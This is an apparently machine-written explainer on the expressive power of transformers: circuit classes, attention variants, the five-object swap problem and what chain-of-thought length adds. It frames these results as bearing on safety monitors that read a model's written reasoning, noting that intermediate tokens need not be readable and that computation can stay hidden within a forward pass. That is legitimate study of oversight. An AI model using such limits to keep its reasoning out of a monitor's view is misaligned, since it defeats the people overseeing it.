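# What the expressivity limits of transformers imply for safety monitoring and capability forecasts

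## What is meant by the expressivity of a transformer?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in a text and produces the next small piece of it, and a language model writes longer passages by running the network repeatedly. What the network computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A transformer's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Theorists have spent several years working out what this set contains, mostly by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, a much older model of computation.

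AI safety researchers care about these results because they bear on monitoring and forecasting. One way to supervise a language model is to have a monitor, usually another language model, read the reasoning that the first model writes before it answers. If a single run of the network can do only a little step-by-step work, long reasoning may have to appear in that text, and a monitor built from a transformer has the same limit on what it can check. Forecasters want to know which abilities a design can never have. Both uses depend on exactly what the theorems assume.

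### From text to the next token

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives a standard definition of a transformer. The network works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position. Then $L$ layers update all the vectors, one layer after another, and $L$ does not depend on the length of the text.

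Within each layer, information moves between positions by attention. From its current vector, every position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplication with a matrix of weights. The match between one position's query and another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}})}$$

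Position $i$ receives the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its share $\alpha_{i,j}$. The layer adds this sum to the position's old vector, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. In models that write text, a mask restricts the sum to positions $j \le i$, so no position draws on later ones.

After the top layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. This process, from the input tokens to the next token, is called a forward pass. The new token is added to the end of the text, and the next forward pass begins.

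Theorists compare transformers with other models of computation by turning them into machines that answer yes or no. A formal language is a set of strings, for example all strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. A transformer recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. Kolaitis and Sengupta replace the final choice of a token with a single number between 0 and 1, and count a half or more as acceptance. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) uses the output tokens instead. If $f(w)$ is the token that the network produces after text $w$, then each token $a$ defines the language of all texts $w$ with $f(w) = a$. Under this definition, a monitor that outputs either "safe" or "suspicious" already recognises a language, the set of transcripts it flags.

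### Where information can travel

The vectors can be arranged in a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Attention in layer 21 combines vectors that came out of layer 20 at the same position or earlier ones, so information moves up one layer at each step. If the network works something out at position 50 in layer 20, position 51 can use it from layer 21 onwards, but not in layer 20 or below. Software usually stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but this doesn't change which vectors each layer can use.

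The top layer's output vector affects later computation only through the choice of the next token, which enters the following forward pass at the bottom layer. The token carries much less information than the vector can hold. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

The formal definition of repeated generation has the same structure. Kolaitis and Sengupta write $F$ for the function from a string to the next token, and define the text after $i$ steps as the text after $i-1$ steps followed by $F$ of that text. Only the string passes from one step to the next. Anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute every internal vector, whether or not it was stored. So a calculation can continue for more than $L$ layers only through tokens, which is why researchers measure a model's opaque serial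 depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable intermediate result. The tokens may not be informative to a human reader, however. Later positions can also use intermediate results that earlier positions computed but did not write out, as long as there are higher layers left to process them.

### Circuits as a measure

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, and one gate gives the output. The circuit's size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the running time if all gates work in parallel. Because each circuit handles inputs of only one length, theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. A transformer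 resembles a circuit in that it has a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all positions at once. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, survey research on this comparison and use four classes of problems that matter throughout the subject.

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. For example, a circuit can check whether a string of bits contains two 1s in a row by using one AND gate for each neighbouring pair and a single OR gate over all their outputs. This circuit has depth 2 for every string length.

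TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With some constant inputs attached, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least $k$ 1s. A string has exactly $k$ 1s if it passes the test for $k$ and fails the test for $k+1$. An OR of the results for all odd $k$ computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. This circuit has depth 4 for strings of any length.

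NC1 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. State tracking means following a state through a sequence of updates, such as working out whether a series of rearrangements returns five objects to their starting order. A circuit can merge neighboring rearrangements in pairs rather than go through them one at a time. This halves the list each round, so 1,000 rearrangements take ten rounds. Each merge needs only a small fixed circuit because five objects have just 120 arrangements. Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so a TC0 solution for it would put all of NC1 inside TC0.

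P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length. An example is deciding whether a given context-free grammar can generate a given string. This problem is among the hardest in P, in the sense that a shallow circuit for it would give shallow circuits for every other problem in P.

Each class contains the one before it (AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P). Only the first inclusion has been proved strict, since neither parity nor majority has AC0 circuits. Most complexity theorists believe the others are strict too, but nobody has proved it. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Many limits on transformers therefore come with a condition, such as "unless TC0 = NC1".

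AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of problems for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it, as Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation has no direct bearing on TC0 and NC1, but it shows that researchers can rely on a false assumption for a quarter of a century, which is a good reason to keep stating the condition that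 TC0 ≠ NC1.

### The assumptions on which theorems turn

Two theorems about parity reach different conclusions but are consistent, because they concern different networks and different standards of success. Hahn proved in 2020 that the predictions of certain softmax transformers cannot approach the true probabilities for parity as strings grow longer. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that recognises parity in the basic sense, which requires only an output on the correct side of one half. The networks also differ in how they encode positions and in how they treat layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists other choices that can change a result, including the number of layers and heads (attention units that run side by side).

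The form of attention is one such choice. Real models use softmax, which gives every permitted position some weight. Theorists often study hard attention, which is easier to analyse and puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. When several positions tie, unique hard attention picks one of them and average hard attention divides the weight equally. If every position has the same score, and the value is 1 for each 1 in the string and 0 for each 0, a head with average hard attention outputs the fraction of 1s, and comparing that fraction with one half computes majority. A head with unique hard attention cannot count this way because it copies the value from a single position.

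Averaging also explains why numerical precision matters. When attention averages over $n$ positions, each gets a weight of $1/n$, and with eight bits after the binary point that weight rounds to zero once $n$ passes 512. With any other constant number of bits, the same thing happens at some other length. Many theorists therefore assume log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. A single forward pass stays within TC0 under log precision and within the smaller class AC0 under constant precision. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) treats constant precision as the setting closest to real implementations, which is literally true because hardware does not add bits as a text gets longer. Kolaitis and Sengupta nevertheless call log precision the common choice, because constant precision obscures the differences between kinds of transformer. Log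 precision is arguably also the better description at practical lengths, since the base-2 logarithm of 256,000 tokens is only about 18.

Expressivity results also differ in whether the width, here the number $d$ of entries in each vector, may grow with the input. Real models have a fixed width, but the theorems showing that transformers can express everything in AC0 or TC0 let $d$ grow polynomially with $n$. Strobl and colleagues regard this as a strong concession, since the number of weights then grows too, and training would have to produce a new network for each maximum input length.

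The same issue arises for circuit families, where it is called uniformity. If each length has a separate circuit and no rule connects them, a family can have answers built in. Strobl and colleagues give the extreme case of a language made up only of strings of 1s. The circuit for length $n$ then needs to store only one answer, so such families can "solve" problems that no computer program can solve. In a uniform family, a single, easily computed rule must describe the circuit for every length, which prevents this. A transformer that uses the same weights at all lengths is already close to uniform.

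Expressivity also depends on masking. Many of the limits concern encoders, which have no mask, while today's language models are decoders, which have one. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that encoders are strictly more powerful recognisers than decoders that write no intermediate tokens, so a limit on encoders also applies to those decoders.

### Representing, learning and performing

An expressivity theorem is about whether suitable weights exist. Proving a positive result takes only one construction, often made by hand, while proving a negative result requires ruling out every possible setting of the weights. Fortnow describes the same burden in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) when he explains why P versus NP is still out of reach. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no neural network of feasible size solves the hard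 problems, whatever its weights.

Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, but training may fail to find weights that solve a task even when they exist. Parity is the standard example. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes it, yet when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on parity in 2020, the networks failed to learn it on strings of only 2 to 50 bits. It would be a mistake to conclude from the experiment alone that no transformer can represent parity, or from the construction alone that any large model will learn it.

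Expressivity also differs from what a particular trained model does on particular inputs, which even the negative theorems only partly constrain. These theorems concern strings of unbounded length, because with a maximum length every language would be finite, a large enough lookup table could handle it, and the distinctions between the classes would disappear. They also require a recogniser to be right on every string, whereas a model that errs on one input in a million can still be useful or dangerous. So if a given kind of transformer cannot represent a task, any such model must make a mistake on some input, but the theorem alone doesn't establish at what length errors begin or how often they occur. In the five-object example, ten rounds of merging cover 1,000 rearrangements and twenty cover a million, so a network with a few dozen layers could in principle have enough depth for any list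 that a person would think to test.

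## What can a transformer compute in a single forward pass?

Theorists first studied hard attention, which is the easiest kind to analyse, then worked towards the softmax attention that real models use. Hard attention cannot compute even a function as simple as parity. Softmax attention can, and one of the simplest problems it seems unable to solve is tracking five objects as they change places.

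### Hard attention and AC0

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise parity or the language of correctly nested round and square brackets. Each head copies from a single position, so fixing a few input symbols can draw a head's attention to them and keep it from reading anything else. Hahn showed that, for any such transformer, one can fix as little as 10% of a long input so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols, where $c$ does not grow with the length. The proof fixes symbols until each head in the lowest layer depends on only a bounded number of inputs. It then treats that layer's outputs as the input to the next layer and repeats the argument until no layers are left.

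This rules out parity, because a long enough string has an unfixed bit with no effect on the output, yet flipping that bit changes the right answer. For brackets, Hahn first fills the first fifth of the string with opening brackets and the last fifth with closing ones. Whether the string is well nested still depends on the middle. The method fails for languages in which one symbol can be enough to decide whether a string belongs. For example, an attention head can check that a string contains only 1s by attending to any 0.

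Transformers can also process nested brackets if the nesting depth is capped. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a hard-attention network with $D+1$ layers that handles nesting up to depth $D$. People rarely nest clauses more than a few levels deep, so Hahn's theorem is compatible with fluent language models. Hahn similarly concluded that models too weak for the formal languages of theoretical linguistics may still approximate natural language well.

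In 2022 Hao, Angluin and Frank proved that every language recognised by a transformer with unique hard attention lies in AC0, which extended the limit from two languages to a whole class. Each head copies from one position, so it picks up little information. As Strobl and colleagues explain, $O(\log n)$ bits are therefore enough to describe what the network computes at each position, and AND, OR and NOT gates can process that many bits in constant depth. Parity is provably outside AC0, so the limit doesn't depend on a conjecture.

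### Parity with softmax attention

Planted symbols cannot make softmax attention ignore the other symbols completely, so Hahn proves a weaker result for it. Changing one symbol before the last in a string of length $n$ changes the final vector at the last position by at most $O(1/n)$. Hahn applies this bound to predicting the next symbol in strings that may end only after an even number of 1s. On long strings, the network must assign nearly the same probabilities after an odd number of 1s as after an even number. As the strings grow, its predictions therefore become no better than those of a model that ignores the preceding text.

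This result does not prove that transformers cannot compute parity, though it is often cited as if it did. The error is understandable, because the paper's introduction states that transformers cannot solve parity or nested brackets unless the number or size of the parameters grows with the input. That claim is too strong for softmax attention if solving the problem just means giving the right answer. Parity is in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak's softmax transformer computes it.

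Their position encoding contains the fraction $i/n$ and the alternating sign $(-1)^i$. One layer averages over the whole string and obtains $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. At position $k$ this matches the fraction in the position encoding, and the sign there gives the parity. A later layer has to collect that signal from one position among $n$, so the signal reaches the output with a weight of roughly $1/n$. The answer is on the correct side of one half, but only just, and by less and less as the string grows, which is exactly what Hahn's lemma requires. Chiang and Cholak also have a version that answers with confidence. It leaves out the small constant that real implementations of layer normalisation add to avoid dividing by zero, and without that constant Hahn's lemma no longer applies. (Training a network to find such weights is a separate difficulty.)

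Hahn's result covers only predicted probabilities. Hahn explained that proving softmax transformers make mistakes on some Boolean formulas would separate TC0 from NC1, which nobody knew how to do.

### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

Theorists show that softmax transformers stay inside TC0 by replacing each layer with a shallow circuit and stacking the circuits. For an input of $n$ tokens and numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits, computing the queries, keys and values takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications at each position, and circuits with majority gates can do both in constant depth. About $n^2$ copies of a small circuit compute the scores for all pairs of positions in parallel. The first terms of a Taylor series give the exponential of each score. The circuit then adds up $n$ exponentials and divides by the total. AC0 circuits cannot do this addition, because it includes counting,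 but TC0 circuits can. The feed-forward network also takes a fixed number of operations per position.

If one layer needs depth $c$, then $L$ layers need depth $cL$. Neither depth depends on $n$, and the number of gates is polynomial in $n$, so the stacked circuits form a TC0 family. The argument fails if $L$ grows with $n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal, in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), showed that at log precision the embedding, attention, feed-forward part and output layer all have circuits that a single simple rule describes for every input length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰*, showed that the bound still holds when every number has polynomially many bits, so the limit does not come from low precision. With polynomially many bits, an input of a thousand tokens could come with numbers a million or a billion bits long.

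The hard part of Chiang's proof is adding many floating-point numbers of very different sizes. The circuit groups them by exponent and adds each group exactly. The groups are so far apart in size that only the two largest sums can affect the rounded total. Chiang also covers softmax attention over exact real numbers, provided that the output is at least $2^{-\text{poly}(n)}$ away from the decision threshold. A further case is average hard attention with exact fractions and no layer normalisation. Chiang acknowledges that nobody computes with such precision, but the theorem shows that more precise arithmetic would not take these transformers beyond TC0.

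### How close transformers come to the bound

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers can compute nearly everything in TC0 if their width may grow with the input, so the upper bound is nearly tight under that condition.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that a constant-depth transformer can compute any function in TC0 if polynomially many padding tokens, which carry no content, are appended to its input. The tokens represent the gates and wires of a circuit that computes the function, and the position encodings record which gate feeds which. One attention layer copies the values computed so far to where they are needed, and the next averages each gate's inputs. Comparing that average with a threshold gives the gate's output. Repeating this pair of layers evaluates the circuit level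 by level.

Without extra width or extra positions, transformers seem to fall short of TC0. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) bound what ordinary encoders can recognise using a logic with counting. This logic can express that a string has twice as many 1s as 0s, or that every even position holds a 0, but not that one position comes before another. It can define every language that fixed-precision encoders with periodic position encodings recognise, and encoders with unlimited precision can recognise every language it defines.

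The logic is strictly weaker than TC0, since none of its sentences is true of exactly the strings in which some number of 0s is followed by the same number of 1s. Its sentences can distinguish positions only by their remainders after division. Let $M$ be a common multiple of all the divisors in a sentence, and take the string of $M$ 0s followed by $M$ 1s. Positions 1 and $M+1$ have the same remainder for every divisor, so swapping their symbols breaks the pattern without changing the sentence's truth value.

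Modelling floating-point arithmetic exactly lowers the limit further. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study networks that round after every operation and have no position encodings. Such a network can recognise that a text contains exactly five copies of a token $a$, but not that it contains more copies of $a$ than of $b$. When it adds many small numbers to a growing total, rounding eventually cancels each new addition, so any count stops increasing at some fixed value. For practical lengths the log-precision bound is probably more informative, for the reasons given earlier, but whether the next problem is provably out of reach depends on which bound is used.

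### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects are in a row, and a list gives $n$ swaps, such as "exchange the second and the fifth". The problem is to find the final order or, in the yes-or-no version, to decide whether the objects end up where they started. An ordinary program can solve it by reading the list once and storing only the current order. With two objects, and a list in which each step is "exchange" or "leave", the problem is parity again.

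The version with five objects is complete for NC1, which means it belongs to NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. Barrington proved the reduction by translating any circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of rearrangements. The list leaves the objects in their original order if the circuit outputs 0 and moves all five around a cycle if it outputs 1.

An input bit becomes a list with one entry, which is the cycle if the bit is 1 and no movement if it is 0. Appending the reverse cycle negates a gate. The list for an AND of two gates with lists $a$ and $b$ is do $a$, do $b$, undo $a$, undo $b$. If either list moves nothing, the other cancels with its reversal. If both move the objects, the four steps may not cancel. For example, let $a$ send the object in place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let $b$ send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The four steps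 together send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, which is again a cycle through all five places. Renumbering the places turns it into whichever cycle the next gate requires, and AND and NOT are enough to build every other gate.

Each level of the circuit makes the list at most about four times as long. A circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ therefore gives a list of at most about $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ entries, which is polynomial in $n$. Every entry is either a five-cycle or leaves everything in place, and four swaps can produce either, so the result also holds for lists of swaps.

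The construction needs at least five objects. With four, repeating the do-and-undo trick three times always leaves every object where it started, and the four-object problem does in fact lie in TC0. Chiang points out that every regular language (one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise) either lies in a class called ACC0 or is complete for NC1, like the five-object problem. If it lies in ACC0, some transformer with average hard attention and suitable position encodings recognises it.

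If TC0 differs from NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can output the final order in one forward pass for swap lists of every length. This limit does not apply to a model that writes down the order after each swap.

Strobl and colleagues describe other problems that have the same status under related conditions. In the table, LOGSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows logarithmically with the input length. It lies between NC1 and P.

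| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Final order of five objects after $n$ swaps | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Truth of a Boolean formula made of 0s, 1s, AND, OR and NOT | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph | LOGSPACE | NC1 ≠ LOGSPACE |
| Whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | P | LOGSPACE ≠ P |

In a single forward pass, a transformer can check whether a Boolean formula is well formed by matching its brackets, but it probably cannot evaluate formulas that can be arbitrarily long and deeply nested.

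### Limits that need no conjecture

Some of the limits have been proved outright. A transformer with constant precision that rounds at every step stays inside AC0, so it provably cannot solve the swap problem, which contains parity, a problem outside AC0. A bit string can be turned into a sequence of swaps by replacing every 1 with a swap of the first two objects followed by a swap of the last two, and every 0 with two swaps of the last two. The first two objects then end up exchanged exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

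Log-precision transformers also cannot compute the permanent of a matrix in a single forward pass, and this limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it, and a log-precision forward pass lies in uniform TC0. But the permanent is probably intractable for ordinary computers too, so we learn little about transformers in particular from this limit.

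In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit for softmax decoders with several layers. The task is to look up a chain of values in tables. Suppose one table gives the city where each person lives, and another gives the mayor of each city in each year. The prompt lists the table of mayors first, then the table of cities, then a person's name, then a year. The model must name the mayor of that person's city in that year.

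The mask makes this order awkward. No position in the table of mayors can use the name or the year, because both come later, so the network cannot prepare the answer there. It has to do the lookups near the end of the prompt, one after another. A decoder with $L+1$ layers can perform $L$ lookups even if it is very small. With only $L$ layers, Chen and colleagues proved, a decoder fails whenever

$$H \cdot d \cdot p \le n^{1/16^L},$$

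where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the dimension of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number. An encoder, which has no mask, needs only about $\log L$ layers.

The proof treats the sections of the prompt as players who exchange messages for $L$ rounds, one per layer. Players with later sections can question players with earlier ones, but the earlier players forget each question once they have answered it, just as the mask keeps later tokens out of earlier vectors. The messages are short compared with the tables, so many different tables produce exactly the same messages. Chen and colleagues track a set of such tables from round to round and show that after round $L$ it still contains tables with different correct answers.

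The proof also didn't need a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it relies on the mask. The paper shows that a comparable limit for encoders, which don't have this mask, would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits, which researchers have been unable to prove for decades.

The theorem places almost no limit on models of realistic size. A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has $H \cdot d \cdot p = 65{,}536$. For a single such layer, the inequality holds only if the prompt has at least $2^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{77}$, and each further layer multiplies the exponent by 16. The theorem does establish that for some tasks one more layer can replace an enormous amount of width. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives an earlier result for a single layer that requires only that the functions to be composed have a domain larger than the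 layer's parameters, but it shows only that the layer errs with some probability.

### The conjectures in late 2026

For log-precision transformers, the limit on swaps depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. Whether TC0 equals NC1 and whether it equals P both appear to be open as of early December 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits a central open problem and notes that strong bounds are missing even at depth three. One known obstacle is the natural-proofs barrier. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that if a large family of proof methods worked against a class of circuits, it would also break any cryptographic scheme of a certain kind that those circuits can compute. TC0 circuits can probably compute such schemes.

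On October 6 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One of them shows that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory. This result concerns LOGSPACE but does not separate it from TC0. Fortnow (2026) judges in *Open No More* that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to a resolution.

VP ≠ VNP, proved in November, is a lower bound for circuits, but it does not settle the open question of whether constant depth is enough for the swap problem. Anthropic's proof shows that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix need size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which is more than any polynomial, as Computational Complexity reports. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Both bounds are far below the size of the best known circuits, which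 is about $2^n$ according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns circuits of any depth that add and multiply exact numbers, and it shows that they cannot compute the permanent, a very hard problem, with polynomial size. The swap problem, by contrast, is easy for any ordinary computer.

The conjecture could turn out to be false. Besides the exponential-time hypothesis, two other widely trusted assumptions were refuted in October. The 3SUM hypothesis held that deciding whether three of $n$ numbers add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points takes about $n^3$. Researchers had tried for decades to find faster algorithms for both problems, and had used the hypotheses to derive the hardness of many others. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic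 APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take $O(n^{1.9992})$ and $O(n^{2.9995})$ steps, respectively. Anthropic's model Claude found the underlying method and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

The reductions between these problems still hold, so the speed-up now extends to every problem connected with the two hypotheses. Barrington's theorem would similarly turn a constant-depth circuit for the five-object problem into constant-depth circuits for Boolean formulas and the rest of NC1, so the limits in the first two rows of the table would both fail. The grammar problem might stay out of reach, since TC0 could equal NC1 and still differ from P. Unconditional results would not change. For example, Chen and colleagues mention an earlier proof that a single attention layer must be large to solve 3SUM, which a slightly faster algorithm for ordinary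 computers does not affect.

Even a refutation might change little in practice. For a billion numbers, going from $n^2$ to $n^{1.9992}$ steps saves less than 2%, before counting any overhead in the new algorithm. A TC0 circuit for the swap problem could have a constant depth of many thousands, or a polynomial size too large to build. Transformers with a hundred layers would then be no better at following swaps than they are now.

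## How much does a written chain of thought add?

A chain of thought consists of intermediate tokens that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Each token comes from a new forward pass, so the number of layers no longer limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence. The gain depends on the chain's length. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays inside TC0. A chain about as long as the input is enough for the swap problem, and chains of polynomial length are enough for every problem in P.

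### Five swaps written out

Suppose objects A, B, C, D and E start in places 1 to 5, and the prompt lists five swaps. The model writes the new order after each one:

| Next swap in the prompt | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| places 2 and 5 | A E C D B |
| places 1 and 3 | C E A D B |
| places 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| places 1 and 5 | B E D A C |
| places 2 and 4 | B A D E C |

The model needs only the previous row and the next swap to write each row. Five objects have 120 orders and ten possible swaps, so a feed-forward network can store the outcome of all 1,200 combinations. A list of a million swaps takes a million rows but no extra layers.

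*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gain to depth. When the model writes a result back into the text, the result's depth in the computation returns to zero, so the model can use all its layers for the next swap. The result doesn't have to be readable to a person, since one arbitrary symbol for each of the 120 orders would work as well as the letters.

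The model must also find the right swap for each row, which takes some care because attention computes averages rather than counts. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a construction. When the model is about to write row $k$, one head spreads its attention equally over a start marker and the rows so far, which yields the number $1/k$. The $j$-th swap in the prompt carries the number $1/j$. Multiplying the two does not reveal a match, since the product is always largest at $j = 1$. The construction therefore uses what Merrill and Sabharwal call a layer-norm hash, which turns a pair of numbers into a vector of length 1:

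$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\lVert (x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y) \rVert}$$

The inner product of $\phi(1/k, 1)$ and $\phi(1/j, 1)$ is 1 if $j = k$ and smaller otherwise, so hard attention picks out the $k$-th swap.

The same method works for any machine with a fixed number of states if the transformer writes the current state instead of the current order. A transformer can therefore recognise every regular language by writing $n+1$ tokens for an input of length $n$.

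### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard idealisation of a computer. It has a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the new state, the symbol to write, and whether the head steps left or right. A single token could describe the order of five objects, but not the whole tape, which can be as long as the computation requires.

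Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token per move, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction. The tape appears nowhere in the text. Before each move the model reconstructs the one cell it needs, in three steps that Kolaitis and Sengupta set out:

1. Add up all the head movements so far to find the head's position.
2. Find the most recent move at which the head was in that position.
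3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, use the symbol from the input, or a blank.

A feed-forward network then looks up the rule and produces the next token.

For example, a machine can add 1 to 011 (3 in binary) by starting with its head on the rightmost cell, cell 3. The first two moves turn the 1s in cells 3 and 2 into 0s and step left. The third turns the 0 in cell 1 into a 1 and steps right, leaving 100 (4 in binary) on the tape. To write the fourth token, the model computes the head's position as 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. The head was last in cell 2 at the second move, which wrote a 0, so the model reads a 0 even though the prompt still shows a 1 there. One move later, it finds the 0 in cell 3 in the same way.

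Attention with equal weights again gives an average, here the head's position $h$ divided by the number $i$ of tokens. The denominator changes from token to token, but the hash removes its effect, because $\phi(h/i, 1/i) = \phi(h, 1)$. So a position of 3 produces the same vector whether the model stored it as 3/8 or 3/20. If the head has visited the cell several times, an extra term in the attention score makes attention select the most recent visit.

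Simulating a machine for $t$ steps takes $t$ tokens, plus the tokens of the output. The number of layers is fixed, and the weights are the same for all input lengths. The construction relies on average hard attention and log precision. It also departs from standard designs in two ways. The mask hides the current position as well as later ones, because the current position would otherwise match itself in step 2, and layer normalisation can apply to a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole.

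### What each length of chain buys

Write $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that transformers can decide with $O(t(n))$ written tokens on inputs of length $n$, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ for those that a Turing machine can decide in $O(t(n))$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The simulation above gives the left half. For the right half, an ordinary machine runs the transformer. At each of the $n + t(n)$ positions it goes through all earlier positions, and each pair takes a few operations on short numbers. This half needs neither hard attention nor the modified normalisation, so it also limits more realistic log-precision models.

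A second upper bound concerns memory. A computer simulating the transformer can store just the text and recompute each vector when needed, so anything a transformer can compute by writing $t(n)$ tokens can also be computed with about $t(n) + \log n$ memory.

| Tokens written | Enough for | Never more than | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | no known gain | TC0 (Li and colleagues) | log precision, numbers with a fixed binary point |
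| about $n$ | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine does in linear time | roughly quadratic time, linear memory (Merrill and Sabharwal) | log precision; for the "enough" column also average hard attention and modified normalisation |
| polynomial in $n$ | all of P | P (Merrill and Sabharwal) | the same as for about $n$ tokens |

A short argument by Li and colleagues shows why logarithmic chains stay in TC0. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only $n$ possible chains of $\log_2 n$ tokens. A circuit can run a forward pass on every prefix of every chain and check that the next token is the one the transformer would have written. These checks all run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. The same argument shows that a constant-precision transformer with such a chain stays in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal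 had proved only that logarithmic chains stay within LOGSPACE, and knew of no concrete problem on which such chains would help.

This result does not imply that ten tokens of real text are worthless. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ten binary symbols allow 1,024 chains, but ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow $10^{50}$. The theorem only needs the number of chains to be polynomial in the prompt length $n$, and $10^{50}$ is roughly $n^{16.6}$, but nobody could build a circuit that large.

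With a chain of thought of about $n$ tokens, a transformer can solve the swap problem. A single forward pass provably cannot do this at constant precision, but at log precision that holds only if TC0 ≠ NC1, which is unproven. Chains of this length cannot recognise all context-free languages unless some algorithm does so in about quadratic time, and the best known algorithms, which rely on fast matrix multiplication, are slower.

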